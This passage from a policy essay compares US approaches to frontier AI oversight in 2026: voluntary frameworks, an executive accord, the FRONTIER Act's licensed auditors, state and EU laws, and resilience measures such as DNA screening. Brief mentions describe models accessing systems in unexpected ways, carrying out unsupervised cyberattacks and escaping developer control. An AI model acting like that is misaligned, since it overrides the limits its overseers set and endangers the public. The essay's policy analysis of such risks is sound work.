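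### The framework of August 2026

The agencies finished the order's voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this two days later and said the White House would discuss the framework with companies the next day, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of offensive cyber ability that companies could decline. The White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

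More than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish its framework for testing AI models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the White House had previewed the framework to selected companies and had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

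Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The government released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. The two sides reached an agreement over the documents in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key ones, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2 November).

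### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump signed a separate voluntary accord with six technology executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which had signed an agreement with CAISI in May, did not sign.

The accord has four steps, which the Free Press Journal set out in *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*:

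1. The company puts controls on its models.
2. An internal team monitors whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor checks them too.
4. A committee of the company's board reviews the findings.

None of the steps involves a government test. Rugaber and colleagues noted that some of the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

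The accord, the executive order and the CAISI agreements differ in who examines the models and what the examiners look for.

| | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who examines models** | CAISI | Security agencies, with the NSA director deciding which models qualify | Company staff and hired auditors |
| **Main subject** | National security risks | Cyber abilities | The company's own controls |
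| **Known participants** | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | No public list | SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic |
| **Can officials block a release under it?** | No | No | No |

### The SI Force and its deadlines

The Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, is a White House task force that coordinates federal policy on AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". He announced it on 4 October and made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, its chair. The other members are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force does not replace CAISI or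 the NSA as a tester.

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day work period that should end in mid-February 2027. Its members also commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on cybersecurity, on biosecurity and dual-use applications, and on the control of models (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The report could give the administration a reason to extend its tests to biology.

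On 3 December the task force met the six companies that had signed the accord, and they agreed on the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

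The auditors have no deadline. A board committee that meets in late January may therefore have received little from an auditor hired a month earlier, and the standards may be only days old.

In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House says the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This responds more to the summer's incidents than to deliberate misuse.

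### Companies that decline

The obvious objection to a voluntary system is that the companies most in need of testing may stay out of it. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June the White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models for review, although OpenAI, Google and others were already doing so. Meta later signed the September accord, which did not commit it to government tests.

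Voluntary testing can lose much of its benefit if one company stays out. Suppose that five careful companies each have a 1% chance a year of releasing a model that causes a disaster, and that a sixth, which is in a hurry, has a 5% chance. The expected number of disasters is 0.1 a year. If testing halves the risk from each company that takes part, the expected number falls to 0.05 with all six companies but only to 0.075 without the sixth, so half the possible benefit is lost.

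The administration can reply that companies feel pressure even without a law. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns clients that voluntary schemes tend to become expected standards, and that a company that stays out may hurt its reputation. Such pressure works best on large American companies that want government contracts and good relations with officials. It would have less effect on small developers, or on foreign ones reluctant to show their models to an American spy agency. If officials pushed harder, the system would become less voluntary, and companies would face compulsion without the published rules and rights of appeal that a law could provide.

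### Secret criteria

Because the threshold is classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will pass. The public also gets no chance to comment on the threshold, though it usually does for a federal standard. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". Stan complains that the secrecy favours established companies, which have seen rules that their smaller rivals have not.

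There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A published cyber test could show attackers which methods the government fears most, and developers could train their models on the questions. The order lets a developer ask about a model while it is still under development, which makes the secrecy less of a problem.

These reasons do not apply to the rest of the framework. The government could publish how a company applies, who sees its model, how long a review lasts and how a company can dispute a decision, all without revealing any test questions. Examination boards similarly publish a syllabus but keep the exam paper secret. Some details of the threshold may need to stay classified, but that does not justify hiding the whole procedure.

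### The NSA as judge of its own standard

The NSA director helps to set the threshold and also decides which models pass it. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that this concentrates authority and leaves no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while cleared officials keep the final decision. It also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, publish criteria for trusted partners.

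These centres take no money from the developers whose models they would assess, and already have secure buildings and technical staff. But they depend on government sponsors, including some of the agencies whose work they would check, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. An extra assessor would also use part of a 30-day window that is already short.

In the administration's favour, few organisations know as much about cyberattacks as the NSA, and a mistaken designation does little harm while participation is voluntary. The NSA's own interests may be a larger worry. It breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, and early access to a model that finds software flaws would help with both. If it wanted to exploit a flaw, it would have a reason not to tell the people who could repair it.

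Moving the decision to CAISI would not necessarily make it independent. In November, PBS News carried an Associated Press report, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), that officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### Promises without penalties

Companies face no fine for leaving the order's framework or missing a deadline under the accord. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also told reporters that the companies' futures were at stake if something went wrong and that they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But none of the accord's four steps lets one company see another's audit, so the companies have no way to check on each other.

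Companies sometimes hold back without being forced. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. This is evidence for the voluntary approach, but OpenAI was under intense public attention after the summer's incidents, and one decision can't show what a company would do if a rival were about to take the lead.

The FTC can also act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely advertised a completed audit would risk legal action. A company that openly abandoned the accord would be harder to punish, because it would not have deceived anyone. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harm.

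The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Congress could then set penalties for not following them, but the companies, their boards and the auditors they hire would still be the ones checking the models.

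## The case for company tests and outside auditors

A third camp wants a law that divides the work roughly as the September accord does. Developers would have to publish and follow their safety methods, government-licensed private auditors would check them, and officials would intervene only when a catastrophe seemed close.

The best-known bill of this kind is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill's licensed auditors are called independent verification organizations, an idea that the nonprofit Fathom developed and promoted. OpenAI has endorsed the plan, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

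### Why use private auditors?

A developer has a model's training records, its earlier versions and the engineers who know how to get the most out of it. The developer can also start testing months before outsiders see the model. Supporters of company tests want developers to run them for these reasons, but they also want outside auditors because these advantages don't make a developer's reports trustworthy.

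Private auditors can also charge clients enough to compete with AI companies for scarce experts. Most federal salaries stop at around $200,000 a year, and AI companies often pay researchers several times that. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and staff from government safety institutes to set up auditing firms.

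King's main argument is that auditors could replace their methods as models changed, whereas today's tests would soon be out of date if Congress wrote them into law. He traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete over how to meet them.

Several auditors working in parallel should also be less of a bottleneck than one understaffed agency. But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than an industry of private assessors built from scratch. I expect this to be true at first, because an existing government team can start sooner than a firm that has yet to be set up. The advantage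 would shrink if the number of developers grew.

### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The bill applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out three tiers, and each includes all the duties of the tier below.

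| Tier | Money test, over the past 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly compliance audit; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire an independent verification organization for continuing assessment |

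About five companies would fall in the top tier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

A company falls into the top tier only if it meets both the spending and revenue thresholds, so King warns that one could spend well over $10 billion on research and stay out of that tier because it has nothing to sell yet. The gap is wider than he suggests, because with revenue below $50 million the same company would not count as "large" either and would not need a framework or an audit. If it also kept its model in-house, it would not have to publish a report on the model, since that duty begins with deployment, though it would still have to report serious incidents.

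King also complains that the government could raise the computing threshold but not lower it as training became more efficient. He suggests letting officials move the threshold in either direction and adding tests of ability as another way for a model to qualify.

### What a framework must contain

A framework is a company's written plan for managing catastrophic risk. The company must explain how it decides whether an ability is dangerous, how it checks each model for such abilities, and how the results affect its decisions to release the model or use it internally. The plan must also cover how the company protects the model's parameters from theft, responds to incidents, and uses outsiders to assess risks.

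The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

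The *FRONTIER Act* bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts help with weapons only if it is "not publicly available". It excludes information that people can find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A company could therefore point to a textbook, but apparently not to a rival's chatbot that gives the same answer. Otherwise, the help from a long series of models might never count, because each model adds almost nothing to the one before.

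### What the auditors would judge

If a company's framework promises one week of red-teaming before each release and the company does exactly that, it would pass the yearly compliance audit, which checks only whether the company did what it said. A week might still be far too short. The independent verification organization is responsible for judging that, but only the very large developers must hire one.

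The organization asks whether the company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, for society as a whole rather than for the company. The release in the earlier example is worth $7 billion to society but has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, so it should fail the assessment until safeguards cut that chance below 0.07%. Nobody can measure such a chance that precisely, so two honest auditors could easily disagree.

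The auditor can see unredacted records and interview staff at any time. At least every six months, it must report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company can't negotiate changes to a finished report before officials see it. The company has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the auditor then has seven days to judge whether the plan is adequate. The public gets a redacted copy of the report.

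The July bill does not require a fresh test of each new model. An auditor must list its benchmarks and methods to get a licence, and could run its own tests, but it could also mostly review the company's. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which was about an earlier draft, called this kind of assessment "an independent crash test of the products themselves", and that is too generous to the July bill. How much a review would miss depends on how good the company's tests are, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that reliable tests remain "notoriously difficult" to build.

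### The Under Secretary

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license auditors, receive incident reports and write most of the detailed rules. To license an auditor, the Under Secretary must find that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the auditor strays materially from its plan, loses its independence or relies on obsolete methods. An auditor also loses its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the company ignored its advice.

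This is a lot of work for an office that the bill barely describes. The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, and the only funding the bill provides is fees to cover the cost of registering companies. King notes that the June draft had given the job to CAISI and authorised $100 million a year through fiscal year 2029.

The office would also have only 180 days to write its licensing rules. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the rules would be due in July. Very large developers would have a year to hire an auditor after one with room for a client first received a licence. If that happened in October 2027, they could wait until October 2028. If no auditor qualified, the duty to hire one would never begin. The government could therefore still hold up the checks, although this would not delay the models.

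### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". An auditor that finds such a risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order at once if there was no time to warn the company. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide, and would have to show that the evidence supports the order. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. Disobeying either order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

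Except on constitutional grounds, courts could not review a provisional order until a final order is issued, so an official could halt a harmless model for weeks without persuading a judge. In return, companies would get protection from other parts of the government, because no official, including the president, could use a different law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

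"Imminent" may also have a broader meaning in the bill than in ordinary use. The bill defines the term as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so only the risk has to be present or impending, not the catastrophe itself. Read literally, this could cover a model that makes a biological attack more likely today, even if nobody is known to be planning one. Anthropic's draft, which has similar damage figures, seems to give officials less discretion. A court might still decide that Congress meant "imminent" in the ordinary sense.

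### State laws

The bill grew out of a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published in June. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing that provision.

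The July bill narrows the override of state law to disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. King quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had called the June draft "net-negative as written", calling the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objects to overriding state safeguards, and also objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

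The narrower ban has no expiry date, so on those three subjects the states would lose more than they would have in June. It is also unclear which laws the ban covers. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. King takes this to mean new state laws, but Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at existing laws in California and New York, and at Illinois's SB 315. A company and a state attorney general could each find support for opposing readings. Congress could settle this by setting a date after which obligations count as new.

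### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act relies on the same kind of auditor as the FRONTIER Act but would require approval before a model's release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could release a model in March even if its auditor had doubts about it and planned to explain them in a June report. The auditor could ask the Secretary for an emergency order, but only if the risk was imminent.

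*Check Before Launch*, a memo from the centrist think tank Third Way, also argues for mandatory vetting before release, and would accept either CAISI or private verifiers to do it. Vetting before release is the better design if the main fear is an open-weight release. But it also weakens the case for private auditors, because a slow auditor would delay the product. Companies would look for fast auditors, who could most easily save time by asking fewer questions.

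### Laws that already exist

California, New York and the European Union have already put company testing into law. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York amended its RAISE Act to closely resemble SB 53, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can comply with them.

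| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **National security harms named** | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks by a model acting alone, loss of control | Much the same as California | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| **Who tests** | The developer | The developer | The developer, usually with outside evaluators under the Code |
| **What government receives** | Incident reports, normally within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports within 72 hours; a registration statement | The company's framework, a report on each model and incident reports |
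| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two state laws use the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and put their heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a framework and follow it, but neither law requires them to hire an auditor. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers models that give expert-level help with CBRN weapons or carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but not models that help a human hacker. The FRONTIER Act would cover that help by adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons.

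The fines differ even more than the duties. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, a 3% fine is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary fine is up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, so a month-long violation could cost about $30 million.

The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must then test the model, including by simulated attack, and must also reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act describes systemic risk broadly, while the Code is more specific and adds large-scale harmful manipulation to the dangers in the table. Companies that sign the Code send the EU's AI Office their framework and a report on each model. They must also use independent evaluators unless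 the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show some other way that it complies.

The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, which no official can do under the two state laws. It may do so if a company's documents leave unclear whether the company is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the EU's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through its usual interface or, if necessary, its source code. If the office finds a serious risk, the European Commission can order the company to restrict or withdraw the model. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these powers and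 for the fines, a year after the duties began. Companies do not need the office's approval before releasing a model.

### Who pays the auditor

The main objection to private auditors is that the companies they judge also choose and pay them. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and $27 million for other work, and it approved accounts that hid enormous debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set up a body to inspect auditors, barred them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and made lead audit partners rotate every five years. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

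The bill protects auditors' independence better in the simpler yearly compliance audit than in the more important audits by independent verification organizations. It bans financial ties between a company and its compliance auditor and forbids payment that depends on the result, but it leaves conflict-of-interest rules for the verification organizations to the Under Secretary. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report each year on whether these organizations were actually independent. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check an auditor's findings.

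The threat of losing its licence should discourage an auditor from being lenient, especially if it has many clients. Suppose an auditor makes $20 million a year from each of three AI companies. If it honestly reports that one company failed, it might lose that client and $20 million a year. If it hides the failure and is caught, it might lose its licence and all $60 million. Leniency therefore pays if the chance of losing the licence is below one in three. An auditor with only one client loses $20 million either way, so leniency pays unless it is certain to be caught. If several auditors compete for about five very large developers, most will have one or two clients. The competition that King welcomes would therefore make each auditor more dependent on the companies it judges.

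Lawsuits won't do much to keep auditors honest either. The bill makes a licensed verification organization immune from claims over a catastrophe, unless a seriously injured victim, or the family of someone killed or seriously injured, can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, auditors might all refuse the job, since claims from a single epidemic would bankrupt them. But this immunity is so broad that a merely careless auditor would owe the victims nothing.

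There is good evidence from pollution auditing that it matters who pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. Rechecking would be harder for AI, because a model is much harder to measure than a smokestack, but random assignment and a central fund would work in much the same way.

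The FRONTIER Act has neither. A fund could also pay for the computing that an investigation needs, which is already expensive. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used $400,000 worth of tokens (the units in which companies charge for AI use) to investigate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paid for them, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). California's legislature has since passed SB 813, a bill under which the state would certify independent verifiers by 2028.

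## The case for strengthening defences instead

A fourth camp thinks most of this attention to models is misplaced. Its members would focus instead on the defences an attacker must still get past after using a model: companies that sell synthetic DNA, laboratories that spot outbreaks, and engineers who repair software. They call their aim resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand an attack and recover from it.

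*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sets out the current version of this view. The three researchers call AI "transformative" and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly, which will limit the pace of its effects. They want many kinds of defence and call resilience "the most neglected component today". Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier described AI as a "normal technology" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The phrase is easy to misread, because they counted electricity and the internet as normal too.

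### Harm depends on the user

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, begin with phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords. These emails contain a link to click, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is not shown to the model that writes the email. A developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Biology is similar, because most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask about is ordinary laboratory science.

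They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use what it produces. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful no matter who asks for them.

The argument works well for a single email but less well for an AI agent that breaks into a network, because the agent has to examine the network and so has more evidence of what its user wants. The user could still pose as a professional security tester who has the owner's permission. A developer can also review everything an account has asked for, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider far easier than judging one request at a time. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a direct reply to them, accepts several of their points but rejects any blanket rule about where precautions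 should go.

Testing can still be useful even if this argument is right. Although the harm from a model's answer depends on the user, the model's ability to find a serious flaw in a bank's software depends mostly on the model and its tools. Testers can measure that ability without knowing who will use the model.

### Skill and materials

The second argument is that a lack of information rarely stops people from making biological weapons. They also need materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people can't fully put into words. An experienced biologist may see at a glance that cells are healthy but be unable to explain how they know. Olvera says in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn such skills from hands-on mentors, not from reading.

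The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley bases her argument on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. Her paper *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, which took five years to produce it. The factory's staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them, and they then needed three more years to adapt the process to the site. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she added that former American weapons scientists had told her they took about two decades to learn enough about the organisms they worked with.

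She doubts that a chatbot can fill such gaps, because a novice can't tell when its advice is wrong, and because some knowledge belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. She would instead disrupt weapons programmes through export controls and inspections. Export controls force programmes to combine equipment from incompatible sources. The inspections would take place under the Biological Weapons Convention, which currently has no verification system.

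Others think these barriers are weakening. In *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, Hiebert quotes Roger Brent and RAND's Greg McKelvey and Jason Matheny, who say the barriers "are falling apart". Laboratory trials have begun to test how far a model can make up for missing skill.

Much depends on how many stages of the work a model helps with. Suppose a project has five stages and a novice has a 20% chance of completing each. The novice's chance of completing all five is then 0.032%.

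| What the model does | Chance of completing all five stages | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.032% | None |
| Raises one stage from 20% to 40% | 0.064% | 2 times |
| Makes one stage certain | 0.16% | 5 times |
| Raises every stage from 20% to 30% | 0.243% | 7.6 times |

A little help at every stage can therefore matter more than perfect help at only one of them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that assessments should cover the whole process, but they could then also find more danger than a study of a single stage.

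Her historical cases may also overstate the difficulty for some attackers. States wanted weapons that they could produce and store in bulk, while someone trying to start an epidemic might not need a stockpile. But the Soviet smallpox weapon was contagious, and the factory staff still could not make it until its designers came to help.

The tacit-knowledge argument does not apply to cyberattacks, because an attacker can run a program as soon as a model has written it, without a laboratory or materials. People who use the argument against testing in general are applying it too broadly.

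### Abilities that spread

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want protections that don't depend on restricting who has them. Open-weight models are already within months of the best closed ones. Holding back a dangerous model might give officials eight months before an equally capable open-weight one appears. That time is valuable if DNA suppliers, hospitals and software companies use it to strengthen their defences. Otherwise, attackers will face the same defences when they get the open-weight model.

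### The case for open release

Defenders of open-weight models say that officials should judge each release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what is already available. Narayanan and Kapoor helped develop a method for assessing this. In 2024 it indicated that open models added little risk by automating the search for software flaws but substantial risk of sexual images made without consent, so the method does not always favour openness. The software result predates models like Mythos, so it is weak evidence about the risk of releasing a model that strong today.

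Open release also helps defence. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending private code to an AI company or waiting for the government to choose it as a trusted partner. Narayanan and Kapoor report a general conclusion among security specialists that it is better for everyone to have offensive tools than for only attackers to have them. The comparison is then:

**net harm of open release = harm from the extra attacks it enables − harm that defenders prevent by using it**

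In software, the second term could be large, because the model that finds a flaw can also help repair it. In biology it is probably smaller, because a vaccine takes much longer to produce than a software fix. The case for openness is therefore stronger for a model that is good at hacking than for one that is good at virology. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that closed models also have an advantage, because the company can look for misuse and suspend accounts. Nobody can do that when a model runs on the attacker's own computer.

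### Screening DNA orders

Biologists often order custom DNA online from companies that make it. Screening software compares each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the supplier checks that the customer is legitimate. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, note that researchers regard DNA synthesis as the main chokepoint because it turns a sequence on a computer into physical material. They also recall that in 2006 a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer.

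Synthesis companies formed a consortium in 2009 to screen orders voluntarily, and the Biden administration tied federal research money to screening in 2024. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced Biden's framework with a stricter one. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, sets out the main terms:

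- Scientists with federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. They must also check who is buying, alert the authorities to suspicious orders and store their records for eight years or longer.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening software and try to fool it.
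- Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised.
- Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded buyers, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. That figure understates the gap for attackers, who are unlikely to seek federal grants. Screening will stop them only if suppliers check all their customers, which the policy encourages but does not require.

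Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("New US rules on synthetic DNA"), relays other doubts reported in *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about benchtop machines already in use, which the policy does not cover, and about ways to make a dangerous pathogen without synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move to verified screening real progress but is unsure whether NIST will get the money to do its part. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the funding-related gap in coverage, and NTI wants a merged version passed early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

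AI could also make screening harder by redesigning a dangerous protein so that its genetic sequence looks unfamiliar. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four screening programs that their makers had recently updated to catch such redesigns. Two reliably detected altered fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgraded versions of the other two performed better than before. Horvitz still considers new methods urgent because the design tools keep improving.

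Rules differ widely between countries.

| Place | Position on DNA screening |
|---|---|
| United States | Required for federally funded buyers, with full effect in October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 |
| European Union | Proposed law for all sellers, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue; adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Bill stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |
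| China | No national policy, but large suppliers such as BGI say they screen |

An international technical standard for screening has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out that no country has to adopt it. Mehta and Hopkins are more hopeful about market pressure. American buyers account for 30% to 40% of purchases worldwide, so many foreign suppliers would screen to keep them.

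### Disease surveillance

Surveillance limits the damage when prevention fails. Doctors report unusual illnesses, and laboratories test samples from patients, sewage or air travellers. A standard test finds only the germ it was designed for. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can reveal an unknown germ, but it costs more, and analysts must pick out a few suspicious fragments from an enormous amount of harmless material.

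Early detection matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every five days, an outbreak of 100 people grows to 6,400 in a month. Officials who find it at the start can trace and isolate the infected people, which is far harder a month later. Early detection works equally well for natural epidemics and laboratory accidents, so a country benefits from it even if no terrorist ever uses AI.

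The United States started a national system for testing sewage in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, but specialists still find the country's biological defences poor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls US biosecurity governance "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to some kinds of threat. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat the pandemic as a stress test that exposed failures in biological monitoring, and discuss how to build and pay for a system that is always ready. AI may also help, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) asks for at least as much attention to its uses in biosecurity as to its threats.

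### Faster patching and early access

A software flaw stays dangerous until users install a patch that fixes it. AI can speed up the search for flaws and the writing of patches, but engineers must still check that a patch doesn't break anything, and users must install it. In 2017 intruders stole data on about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw for which a patch had been available for about two months. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to repair, usually within two weeks, newly listed flaws that attackers were already exploiting, but it can't order most private companies to do the same.

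Early access, as with Mythos and the trusted-partner stage of Trump's June order, gives defenders a head start. The benefit depends on how quickly the partners repair flaws. Suppose a model can find 1,000 flaws in their systems, and they can repair 60% in 30 days and 90% in 90 days. Attackers would be left with 400 flaws after a one-month head start and 100 after three months. Organisations outside the programme get no head start unless a partner repairs software that they also use. A small-town water company, for example, may depend entirely on its suppliers for repairs.

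### Can defences keep up?

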